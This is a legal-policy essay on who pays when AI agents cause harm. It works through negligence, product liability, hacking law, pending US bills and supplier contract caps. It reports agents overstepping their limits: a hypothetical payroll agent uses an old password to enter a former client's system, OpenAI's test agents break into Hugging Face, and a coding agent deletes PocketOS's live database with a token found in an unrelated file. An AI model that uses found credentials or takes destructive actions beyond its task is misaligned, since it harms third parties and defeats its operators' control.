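Suppose a warehouse business stopped using a three-person payroll company a year ago. The payroll company's owners now tell their agent to fix some bank details that don't match. The agent finds the warehouse's administrator password in an old email, logs into the warehouse's personnel system and enters the wrong bank details for 300 workers. On payday, $900,000 goes to strangers. The warehouse recovers none of it and still owes its workers their wages, so it pays twice. Nobody told the agent to enter the warehouse's system. The payroll company bought the agent from an agent maker, which had built it on a large provider's model.

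### Negligence

The warehouse would most naturally sue the payroll company, whose owners decided what the agent could read and change. In a negligence case, the warehouse must prove that the company owed it a duty of care, did less than a reasonable company would have done, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. The carelessness looks easy to prove, because the owners kept a former client's password where the agent could find it and didn't require anyone to approve the changes.

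A bigger obstacle is that US courts often reject negligence claims from strangers who have lost only money, under what lawyers call the economic loss rule. To get around this rule, the warehouse might argue that the agent damaged its records, or that the payroll company had promised in their old contract to delete its passwords. A case against the model provider would be harder still, because the warehouse would have to show that the provider should have foreseen this behaviour and that it left out a reasonable safeguard, and the provider would hold most of the evidence.

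The best-known decision about a deployer's carelessness is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could claim the discount within 90 days of buying his ticket. The airline refused his claim because its policy did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected that argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The case was also easier than the warehouse's because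 Moffatt was a customer relying on the company's own website.

California has put a similar principle into a statute. Since 1 January 2026, AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or blame someone else. In a Californian court, the payroll company could therefore get close to the barred argument by saying that no reasonable company would have expected an agent to enter someone else's system with an old password.

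### Treating the agent as an employee

If a human clerk had logged in, the payroll company would be vicariously liable, and the warehouse would not have to prove that the owners were careless. A court could treat an AI agent like the clerk, much as the CMA does in British consumer law.

But vicarious liability makes an employer liable for wrongs its employee is liable for, and software can't be liable for anything. A judge would have to ask instead whether a person who did the same thing would be liable. The payroll company could also argue that breaking into another business wasn't part of the agent's job. However, employers are usually liable for an employee's misguided attempts to carry out an assigned task, and the agent's task was to fix bank details.

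Courts can also treat a supplier as its customer's agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts for another. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software, and they all turned him down. He sued Workday instead of the employers. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let *Mobley v. Workday* go ahead because Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated, and Workday denies that it did.

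One suit against a vendor like Workday could replace thousands against employers, which would support the concentration hypothesis. But it might not help applicants whom the smallest employers reject. Title VII applies to an employer's agent only if the employer is large enough to be covered, so a vendor that screens applicants for a 14-person company may be exempt too. Mobley's theory also depends on the vendor doing the employer's job. A provider that rents out a general-purpose model is further from that role than Workday, which sells software for screening applicants.

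### Product liability

Product liability law can hold the companies that made the agent liable. Under strict product liability, the victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. US courts have not settled whether AI is a product or a service. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* reports that in *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a case about the suicide of a 14-year-old user, the court let a product claim against the chatbot's developer proceed. George Mason University (2026) counts seven suits filed in California in 2025 alleging that OpenAI caused or contributed to users' suicides.

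The warehouse would have to say what was wrong with the agent. It might argue that a safe agent would ask before using a password it had found by chance. The agent maker could reply that its customer had left the password where the agent could find it, and the provider could reply that it had supplied only a general tool. Even if the warehouse won both arguments, it would probably face the economic loss rule again. Someone with a physical injury would have a much better claim.

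The EU's new Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. A court can presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered. It can also do so if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. Makers of defective components are liable as well as makers of finished products, so a victim could sue both the agent maker and the model provider. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the product's importer or the manufacturer's EU representative.

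The directive would not help the warehouse even if it were in Germany. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, or the loss of non-professional data. An agent's maker could therefore be liable if the agent wiped the family photographs from someone's laptop, but not if it sent $900,000 to strangers, even though much of the harm that office agents could do is financial.

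### Consumer protection

Consumer protection law mainly targets companies that deal with the public. Suppose the payroll company's website promises that a person checks every change of bank details. If the FTC sued over that promise, it would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them, but not that the owners meant to deceive anyone. The FTC can also sue over unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that this law and state tort law could make AI companies accountable in civil courts, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

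The warehouse cannot bring an FTC case itself. Many state consumer laws allow private suits, but a business that is no longer a customer may not be eligible to sue. Consumer law is therefore better at stopping and penalizing the payroll company than at compensating the warehouse. It reaches the model provider only if the provider made misleading claims of its own, or if the FTC can show that the way it supplied the model was unfair.

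### Hacking law and intent

A clerk who knowingly used the warehouse's password without permission could face charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US hacking law. Among other things, the Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information. When an agent does the same, prosecutors have to find a person with the required state of mind, and the payroll company's owners only meant to tidy up some bank details.

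Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) considers how an owner's knowledge affects their criminal liability when an agent breaks into a computer system. An owner who orders the break-in is as guilty as if they had used any other tool. An owner who gives vague instructions to an agent they know can hack might be guilty if the break-in was foreseeable enough. Guilt is more likely if they deliberately avoided learning how the agent got its results, because courts can treat such wilful blindness as knowledge. An owner who was genuinely surprised by the break-in would be hard to convict, unless they had ignored earlier warnings or disabled safety controls. As of July 2026, no court had ruled on criminal liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) for an agent that hacked autonomously.

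Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, see more room for prosecution, because one provision of the Act covers people who recklessly cause damage. They argue that running a capable model with its safeguards off and a connection to outside networks might be reckless. But the provision applies only to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization", so recklessness is enough for the resulting damage but not for the break-in itself.

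The precedents they cite have the same limit, because both defendants meant to reach other people's systems, whereas nobody at the payroll company meant the agent to enter the warehouse's system. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a student wrote a self-copying program to enter other people's computers, and it did far more damage than he planned. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), Porsche deliberately sent a software update that caused unintended damage to a car's system.

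The CFAA also lets victims sue, but only over a violation of the Act, so the warehouse would face the same problem. Civil courts may find ways around it. A federal judge found that Amazon was likely to succeed on some of its claims against Perplexity, whose AI browser kept shopping in customers' accounts after Amazon told the company to stop. The judge's injunction is on hold during an appeal. According to Alston & Bird, the judge focused on Amazon's withdrawal of permission rather than on whether a person directed each visit. By that reasoning, the warehouse would have a stronger case if it had warned the payroll company to keep its agent out and the agent had returned.

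### When nobody is liable

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

Suppose the payroll company's owners had deleted every password they knew of, tested the agent and limited its permissions, and it still got in. They intended no crime and were not careless. If the agent maker and the provider had also taken reasonable care, none of them would be liable for negligence, and product liability would probably not cover a purely financial loss. The warehouse would then bear the $900,000 loss itself unless a court treated the agent like an employee. AB 316 would not change that, because it removes only one defence and the plaintiff must still prove everything else.

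A payroll company with 60 clerks would be vicariously liable if one of them caused the same harm, however well it had trained them. If it replaces the clerks with an agent, it may avoid that liability. Agents could therefore reduce accountability even at large firms that are easy to find and able to pay damages.

The Trump administration nonetheless prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". But the creators may not be liable in cases like the warehouse's. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports that Anthropic itself has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

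### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had trained the models and was running the agents itself, so it was both the provider and the deployer. No small customer was involved who could be blamed, and OpenAI had enough money to pay damages.

Finding the responsible company still took time. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its agents had done it. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had entered the systems of three other organisations. According to Cohen and colleagues, two of the three had not noticed. Without Anthropic's disclosure, those two might never have known they had anyone to sue.

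About 700 agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face, according to an investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported by Davis Wright Tremaine. No person directed the agents step by step, but people at OpenAI had decided to run the test with reduced safeguards. Some critics called the incident "a case of human hubris, not rogue AI". The decision to reduce safeguards may matter more in court than anything the agents did, because a court can examine what the decision-makers knew.

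Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their reasons whenever they reduce safeguards, because a documented risk analysis can be an effective defence against a claim of recklessness. A company with a legal department is more likely to have such records than a three-person company.

On 29 September, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI broke California's hacking law by knowingly entering Hugging Face's systems without permission. The complaint cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from arguing that its agents acted on their own, and calls the company "both the developer and deployer". Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026) reports that LASST wants the court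 to prevent further hacking. OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

LASST's case has at least two difficulties. The offence it alleges requires OpenAI to have acted knowingly, and AB 316 does not remove that requirement. That may be why the complaint alleges, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were running without proper safeguards. OpenAI may also dispute LASST's right to sue, because California's hacking law gives that right to owners and lessees of affected computers who suffered a loss, and LASST was not the victim.

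California sued OpenAI over the same attack in November. OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). A win for either plaintiff would help establish that a provider is liable for agents it runs itself. It would not settle whether OpenAI is liable for a customer's agent, because the customer would have chosen the task and the permissions.

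### Four bills

Lawmakers and campaigners have proposed bills that place liability on different parties. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create four kinds of claim against developers: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product (Bexis, 2025).

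Under the *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a bill summarized by the Senate Judiciary Committee, a deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. It would also be liable in place of a developer that was insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise impossible to hold to account, and could then seek repayment from that developer. If the developer was in the case and solvent, the court would have to dismiss any deployer that had not modified or misused the system.

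Hawley's later bill with Senator Chris Murphy, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would amend the CFAA to cover both operators and developers of agents. The journalist 葉 (2026) reports in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that operators would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that the agent could hack and had not put reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases against both.

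Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, and would make it easier for third parties to sue them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The second change matters to victims like the warehouse and Hugging Face, which had no contract with the developer whose agent harmed them.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, has written a model bill for state legislatures called the ARCH Act, which it summarises in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). The bill would make developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations strictly liable for catastrophic harm, and would exempt deployers. It defines harm as catastrophic if it kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, causes at least $1 billion in property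 damage, or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure.

The warehouse's prospects would differ greatly under these bills.

| Bill | Who might owe the warehouse $900,000 | What it would have to prove | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | The agent maker or model provider; the payroll company if the developer could not answer | One of the four claims, such as a defect or careless design | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025 |
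| AI Agent Accountability Act | The developer, the payroll company or both | The developer's inadequate safeguards, or the owners' knowledge | Announced on 1 October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | The developer | That the developer's AI caused a harm the bill covers | Draft released in October 2026 |
| ARCH Act | Nobody, because the loss is too small | Not applicable | Model text published in July 2026 |

Reports differ on whether Hawley and Murphy have formally introduced their bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, writes that they have, while LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, writes that they announced plans to do so.

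The ARCH Act could still apply to scattered harm, because it measures losses either per event or over any 12-month period. If courts added separate incidents together and counted lost wages as property damage, a little over 1,100 incidents within 12 months like the warehouse's would reach $1 billion. The provider would then owe compensation for all of them, even if a different small company had been running the agents each time.

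Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would require agents that shop for consumers to protect those consumers' data and follow their instructions. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not settle who bears the loss when such an agent acts without authorisation.

### The case for charging developers

Usually only the developer can change the model. Future of Life Institute (2026), which has also written a product liability bill, argues that frontier developers have exclusive control over design, training data, testing and safety mechanisms. Its ARCH Act summary adds that victims cannot prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory, which is an argument for strict liability in particular. Developers can also use contracts to shift liability onto smaller companies, though both the ARCH Act and the AI LEAD Act would void some such terms. Many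 deployers cannot pay damages, so the developer may also be the only party that can.

These arguments are strongest when the model is at fault. But the payroll company left the password in its email, and neither the agent maker nor the provider could have deleted it. Under the AI LEAD Act, the payroll company would drop out of a federal case once a solvent developer joined, because leaving a password in an email is neither a modification nor intentional misuse. The warehouse might still sue the payroll company for negligence under state law, which the Act overrides only where the two conflict. But if such suits were rare, deployers would have less reason to be careful.

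The Hawley and Murphy bill avoids some of this by keeping both developers and operators liable. But the payroll company's owners did not know that their agent would hack anyone, so they would probably escape liability under the bill's test for operators. The test for developers is stricter, because "should have known" covers people who never considered the risk. Since many capable general-purpose models can do some hacking, most cases against developers would depend on which safeguards were reasonable. That is an ordinary negligence dispute in a civil claim, but negligence is a low threshold for criminal punishment, which Murphy says could include prison for executives.

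Ohm has suggested making both developers and deployers strictly liable when an agent's cyberattack causes serious physical injury or death. Both would then have a reason to prevent the worst harm, and victims would not have to work out whose mistake it was. His proposal would leave the warehouse's financial loss to other laws.

Some critics oppose this kind of legislation altogether. Bexis objects that the AI LEAD Act's findings appear to rest on chatbot lawsuits in which no court had yet decided liability. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* replies that clear liability gives developers a reason to design AI responsibly from the start. The Texas bonds could favour either side, since they reduced both the harm done by oil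 producers and the number of small producers.

### Small developers and open models

The AI LEAD Act uses "developer" for anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, and the committee's summary mentions no minimum size. A five-person agent maker would count as a developer, as OpenAI would, and so would a business that substantially modified a model for its own use.

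Suppose that agent maker sells its payroll agent to 2,000 companies for $1,000 a year each. If each customer has a one in 1,000 chance per year of an accident like the warehouse's, the agent maker can expect two accidents and $1.8 million in damages a year, on revenue of $2 million. If the agent's design causes those accidents, liability should raise its price, because each sale does $900 of expected harm to other people. If customers cause them by being careless with passwords, the higher price would make careful customers pay for careless ones, and a good small company might close. The ARCH Act avoids this problem by exempting deployers, startups and ordinary software developers, but it also leaves out nearly all the harm that small operators are likely to cause.

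Open-weight models are harder to fit into either bill. If the model came from a foreign company that no US court could reach, the AI LEAD Act would make the deployer liable instead. The small business running the agent would then owe damages for a design it had no part in, with little chance of recovering the money from the developer. The Act would require foreign developers to appoint a US representative to receive lawsuits before making a system available in the country, but this would be hard to enforce when anyone can download the model.

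The ARCH Act would make the original developer of an open-weight model strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from the model, including harm from versions that other people had altered. The developer cannot recall the files or see who is using them. Supporters can answer that the developer knew this when it chose to release the model, and that it will take more care beforehand if it has to pay for harm later. But if no insurer will cover harm caused by other people's decisions over five years, the rule could stop the most capable open releases almost as effectively as a ban.

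Users can strip the safety limits out of a model they have downloaded, so under the Hawley and Murphy bill a court would have to decide whether removable safeguards are reasonable. If it decided they were not, releasing any open-weight model with known hacking ability could become a crime. According to 葉, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban such models, arguing that they strengthen defences and increase transparency. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with open models, thinks they are more likely to have the opposite effect.

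## How terms of service pass responsibility down to the customer

AI companies already limit by contract what they owe their customers, whatever Congress does with these bills. A small firm accepts the contract by clicking a button at signup, usually without a lawyer and with no chance to change the wording.

### What the contracts contain

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for what their agents do, share and buy on their behalf. Users must also set appropriate limits and review the agents' actions. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which apply to businesses, make the customer responsible for all activity under its account and for deciding when a person should check the model's output.

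Anysphere makes Cursor, a coding agent that can run on Anthropic's models. Its *Terms of Service* cover customers who sign up without a separate agreement, and its *Master Services Agreement* is for businesses. Under both contracts, a customer who lets the agent run code without approving each step takes on all the risk, including data loss.

| | Anthropic, business terms | Anysphere, standard terms | Anysphere, business agreement |
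|---|---|---|---|
| Promise that the product works | None ("as is") | None ("as is") | It will perform substantially as its documentation describes |
| Most the supplier owes | 12 months' fees | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is more | 12 months' fees, with no cap for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Losses it will not pay for | Indirect losses, lost profits, lost data | Indirect losses, including lost profits | Indirect losses, lost revenue, lost profits, lost data |
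| Claims it covers for the customer | Intellectual property | None | Intellectual property |
| Claims the customer covers for it | Those over the customer's data or banned uses | Those over misuse, broken terms or the customer's data | Those over the customer's data or broken terms |
| Disputes | Arbitration in San Francisco or Dublin | Courts in two Texas counties | Courts in two Texas counties |

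OpenAI's business terms are similar. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to such contracts, quotes a clause in its *OpenAI Business Terms* entry that excludes indirect damages for both sides. OpenAI's 2025 agreement capped liability at 12 months' fees. OpenAI's *Merchant feed terms of service* set a cap of $1,000 for merchants who send the company their product listings.

The fourth and fifth rows of the table describe indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses or legal costs. The suppliers' indemnities cover only intellectual property. The provider may therefore pay for the lawsuit if an agent copies a photographer's picture into the furniture sellers' advertisement, but the sellers pay if the agent sends 10,000 deceptive emails.

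The customer's indemnity is wider, partly because it covers banned uses. For example, Anthropic prohibits customers from violating its usage policy or building competing products, and Anysphere prohibits them from sending it health records or payment card data. A customer who breaks these rules can lose the account and owe the supplier's legal costs.

Companies outside AI also use caps like these. ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability Cap* counts them on 285 of the 352 platforms it tracks, so a small customer who dislikes one supplier's cap will probably find that other suppliers have one too. Large customers have more room to negotiate. The customer's order form overrides Anysphere's business agreement wherever the two conflict, so a company that spends enough can ask for a higher cap in the order form.

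### A $500,000 loss on a $40 subscription

Suppose the two furniture sellers pay $40 a month for a coding agent that maintains their online shop. After a year, the agent deletes their orders and customer records while fixing a slow page. They spend $80,000 rebuilding the records and lose $420,000 in profits.

| Terms that apply | Fees that count | Most they can recover | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
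| Anysphere's standard terms | $240 | $240 | 0.05% |
| Anysphere's business agreement | $480 | $480 | 0.1% |
| Anthropic's business terms, if they rent the model directly | $480 | $480 | 0.1% |

The sellers may not get even that. The contracts exclude most or all of the lost profits, and two of them exclude lost data, which a supplier would argue covers the cost of rebuilding it. If the sellers had let the agent run without approval, Anysphere would also argue that they had accepted the risk. Pursuing the claim would cost more than $480 in any case.

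Customers who bought the agent from an agent maker would not be bound by the model provider's liability cap, because they have no contract with the provider. But they would have to sue the provider in negligence or product liability, and the economic loss rule would probably defeat a claim for purely financial loss. They might recover something from the company that hosts their shop, depending on its contract, or from their own insurer.

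A company that pays $500,000 a year for the same agent has a cap of $500,000 under the same business agreement. Customers' protection therefore depends on how much they spend, which may have little to do with how much they could lose.

All three contracts also ban class actions, so small customers can't combine their claims. If one faulty update wiped out 500 shops like this one, the losses would total $250 million. Under the standard terms, the supplier would owe all the shops together at most $120,000, and each shop would have to bring its own case to recover up to $240.

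### Terms that a court may refuse to enforce

Courts do not enforce every clause. California law, which governs Anthropic's contracts with American businesses, does not let a company exempt itself from liability for its own fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's supreme court held that this rule also invalidates caps on damages for wilful injury. But a provider does not commit wilful injury when its model deletes a database by mistake.

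Gross negligence, an extreme lack of care, is a more promising argument because Anysphere's business agreement lifts the cap for it. But a separate clause excludes lost data and has no such exception, so a customer might escape the cap and still get nothing for its data.

Texas law, which governs Anysphere's contracts, gives small firms a better legal option. The state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act counts a business as a consumer if it has less than $25 million in assets, and makes its protection hard to waive. A customer could argue that Anysphere misled it about the agent's safeguards. Texas's highest court has allowed caps on some warranty claims under the Act, so a claim based on a misleading statement would be stronger than one based on a broken warranty. Texas also voids contract terms that give a customer less than two years to sue, which may explain why Anysphere allows two years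 for claims under state law but only one for federal claims.

In Britain, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 bars businesses from excluding liability for death or injury caused by negligence. Other exclusions in standard terms must be reasonable, even when both sides are businesses. But Irish law governs Anthropic's contracts with British businesses, so the Act may not apply to them. EU rules on unfair terms protect only consumers, although courts in some countries, such as Germany, also review standard terms between businesses.

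One-person firms can miss out on the protections given to businesses and those given to consumers. Anthropic says its terms for individuals cover Claude Code, its coding agent, when someone uses it through a personal plan. A sole trader on such a plan does not get the intellectual property indemnity in the business terms. European consumer law would generally not protect them either, because they are using the agent for work.

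### Strangers and indemnities

A contract binds the people who agreed to it. The warehouse that lost $900,000 never accepted the provider's terms, so no liability cap or arbitration clause in them stops it from suing. It still needs legal grounds for its claim, which may be hard to find.

Indemnities determine who pays if the warehouse wins. Suppose the provider uses Anthropic's terms, the agent maker uses Anysphere's standard terms, and a court orders the provider to pay the full $900,000. The provider could demand the money from the agent maker, because the claim arose from data the agent maker's user supplied, namely an old email containing a password. The agent maker could then demand it from the payroll company for misusing the agent.

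If both demands succeeded, the payroll company would owe $900,000 but could pay only the $200,000 it owns. If the agent maker had $300,000, the provider would be left with the remaining $400,000 despite its contracts, because an indemnity from a tiny firm is worth only what the firm owns.

The demands might fail. Texas courts enforce an indemnity for a company's own negligence only if the contract expressly provides for it, and Anysphere's does not. Anthropic's indemnity has exceptions for its own fraud, wilful misconduct and breaches of law or contract, but does not mention ordinary carelessness.

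People who use a provider's model through another company's product may also have no contract with the provider. One xAI agreement lets a company offer xAI's services to its own customers and leaves the company responsible for those customers, without creating a direct contract between them and xAI. The customers therefore cannot sue xAI for breach of contract, but they also have not agreed to its liability cap.

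As more people open accounts with the same few suppliers, though, more victims will have accepted those suppliers' terms themselves. Anysphere's liability cap covers claims "relating to" its service, and its clause on Texas courts extends to disputes over other people's use of the service. If the warehouse had its own Cursor account, Anysphere could argue that both clauses applied to damage done by someone else's agent, though judges may not accept that. Disney made a similar argument in 2024, claiming that a man's trial subscription to its streaming service required him to arbitrate a claim over his wife's death after a meal at a Disney resort. It dropped the argument after public criticism.

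### PocketOS

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in a test environment, it found login details that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token, which works like a password, in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed the holder to delete data at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host. One command deleted the live data and the backups that PocketOS could see, which took nine seconds, according to Crane.

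The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. Customers were arriving to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

He published an explanation in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken, and he called it a confession. The explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can write a plausible explanation without access to the real cause. The command itself, which Railway confirmed, is much better evidence.

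Railway recovered all the data. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the backups 30 minutes after connecting with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). Crane confirmed this, although by then more than 30 hours had passed since the deletion. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another location. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

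| Party | Role | Public response |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Deployer | Blamed Cursor and Railway, and left the question of Anthropic's responsibility for later |
| Anysphere | Agent maker | None found by Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic | Model provider | None found by Tom's Hardware |
| Railway | Cloud host | Blamed a "rogue customer AI" with too much access, restored the data and changed its system |

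Tom's Hardware looked for responses from Anysphere and Anthropic soon after the data was recovered (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026). Either company may have responded later.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, says narrower tokens existed, including ones limited to a single project, but concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious. Both agree that this token could do far more than PocketOS needed.

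If Railway had not found the data, PocketOS would have had little claim on Anysphere. PocketOS has not said which of the two contracts it had. *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025) records that Anysphere's June 2025 terms made users bear all risks of the agent's suggestions. A January 2026 version, as summarised by ConductAtlas, made users solely responsible for acting on those suggestions. The current business agreement also makes customers responsible for backups.

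That agreement does give a customer one argument, because Anysphere promises in it that its product will perform substantially as documented. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as saying that guardrails "can stop shell executions or tool calls" that might destroy live systems. Anysphere could reply that "can stop" is not a promise to stop every one. Even if PocketOS won that point, the contract would exclude liability for its lost data.

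PocketOS probably had no contract with Anthropic, since it used the model through Cursor. The rental companies, which went without three months of booking data until it was recovered, were even further removed from Anthropic. They could seek compensation from PocketOS, itself a small business, but any claim against the other three companies would face the economic loss rule.

Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers. Cursor's standard terms required arbitration at the time. ConductAtlas' *Cursor Terms of Service* (2026) reports that Anysphere replaced arbitration with the Texas courts on 13 August. The new clause also covers disputes over earlier events, though a court might not apply it to a customer who never accepted it.

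PocketOS got its data back because Railway had a copy and was willing to help, and because 6.8 million views of Crane's post gave Railway a strong reason to hurry. Another small customer fared worse. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asked Railway for the same help after a command inside the database destroyed a children's education company's bookings and financial records. The reply was that Railway's disaster backups covered the deletion of a whole volume, but not commands a customer ran inside an intact database. The post does not say whether an AI agent was involved.

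### Who can take care most cheaply

An influential principle in the economics of law, associated with Guido Calabresi, is that the party that can avoid an accident most cheaply should pay for it. Suppliers can argue that this party is usually the customer. The furniture sellers know which records matter, what the agent needs to access and whether another copy exists, while the maker of their coding agent may not.

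Many programmers on the discussion site Hacker News took this view of PocketOS. They pointed out that Crane had relied on one company for both his data and its backups, and had not checked what his token could do. Cloud hosts take a similar position in their contracts. Vercel's *Updates to legal terms* makes customers responsible for reviewing and authorising what its AI features do.

Full liability would also be hard to price. Suppose two customers each pay $40 a month, and each has a one in 10,000 chance per year of losing its database. If one database is worth $5,000 and the other $500,000, their expected losses are 50 cents and $50 a year. A supplier that could not tell which customer had the more valuable database would have to charge each about $25 a year to cover these losses, and most of the first customer's payment would cover the second customer's risk.

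But small customers cannot retrain the model or find rare faults by testing it. If an agent does something destructive once in 10,000 tasks, a customer who tries it on 20 tasks has a 0.2% chance of seeing the problem. An agent maker whose customers run a million tasks a day would have about 100 examples each day. Similar reports have continued since PocketOS. In September, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

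Crane had also taken some care, using what he considered the best model available and giving the agent written safety rules. Nothing in the software enforced those rules, however. Some of the programmers who discussed the case doubted that a confirmation message would have helped, because the agent could have confirmed the action itself. They preferred to limit what the token could do, which requires the host to offer tokens with narrow permissions and the customer to choose one.

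The host could take one of the most useful precautions once for all its customers. Railway already let customers undo a deletion made on its website for 48 hours, but deletions requested by software took effect immediately. Within days, Railway extended the delay to those requests. If 10,000 customers each spent $200 a year on a separate backup instead, the total would be $2 million a year. Separate backups would still be useful, because the 48-hour delay would not have saved the education company's records.

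A cap gives a rich supplier less reason to take precautions like this, much as having few assets does for the firms in Shavell's model. Suppose a $100,000 improvement would prevent one $500,000 deletion a year. The improvement is worth making, but with a $240 cap, it would save the supplier only $240 in damages. The supplier might make it anyway to protect its reputation. Crane's post shows how quickly one deletion can damage a reputation, but customers without an audience exert less pressure.

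Since neither side can prevent every accident cheaply, the contracts would work better if they divided the risk. Customers could remain responsible for the access they grant and for keeping backups, while suppliers could pay when a safeguard they advertised fails. Suppliers can test those safeguards far more thoroughly than customers, who choose them largely on the supplier's word. The two sides could still disagree about which failure caused the loss. In the PocketOS case, the token was too powerful, the agent used it without permission, and the only backups Crane could reach were three months old.

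## What model providers can see and stop

Contracts limit what model providers owe, but they let providers drop customers who break the rules. An agent that runs on a rented model sends text to the provider's servers at nearly every step, so it stops working if the provider cuts off access. If a few providers serve most agents, they could stop agents run by thousands of small operators without knowing where the operators are.

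### How concentrated the supply is

Nearly all the agents in the index by Staufer and colleagues relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini. Apart from the makers of those models, only Chinese developers ran their own models. Some products depend on a single provider. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build agents, supports only OpenAI's models, so an OpenAI outage could affect every business that relies on Breeze.

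These figures count products, so an agent with ten million users counts the same as one with ten thousand. The index also stops at the end of 2025 and leaves out coding-only tools and kits for programmers. A skilled operator would probably use such a kit to run an open-weight model.

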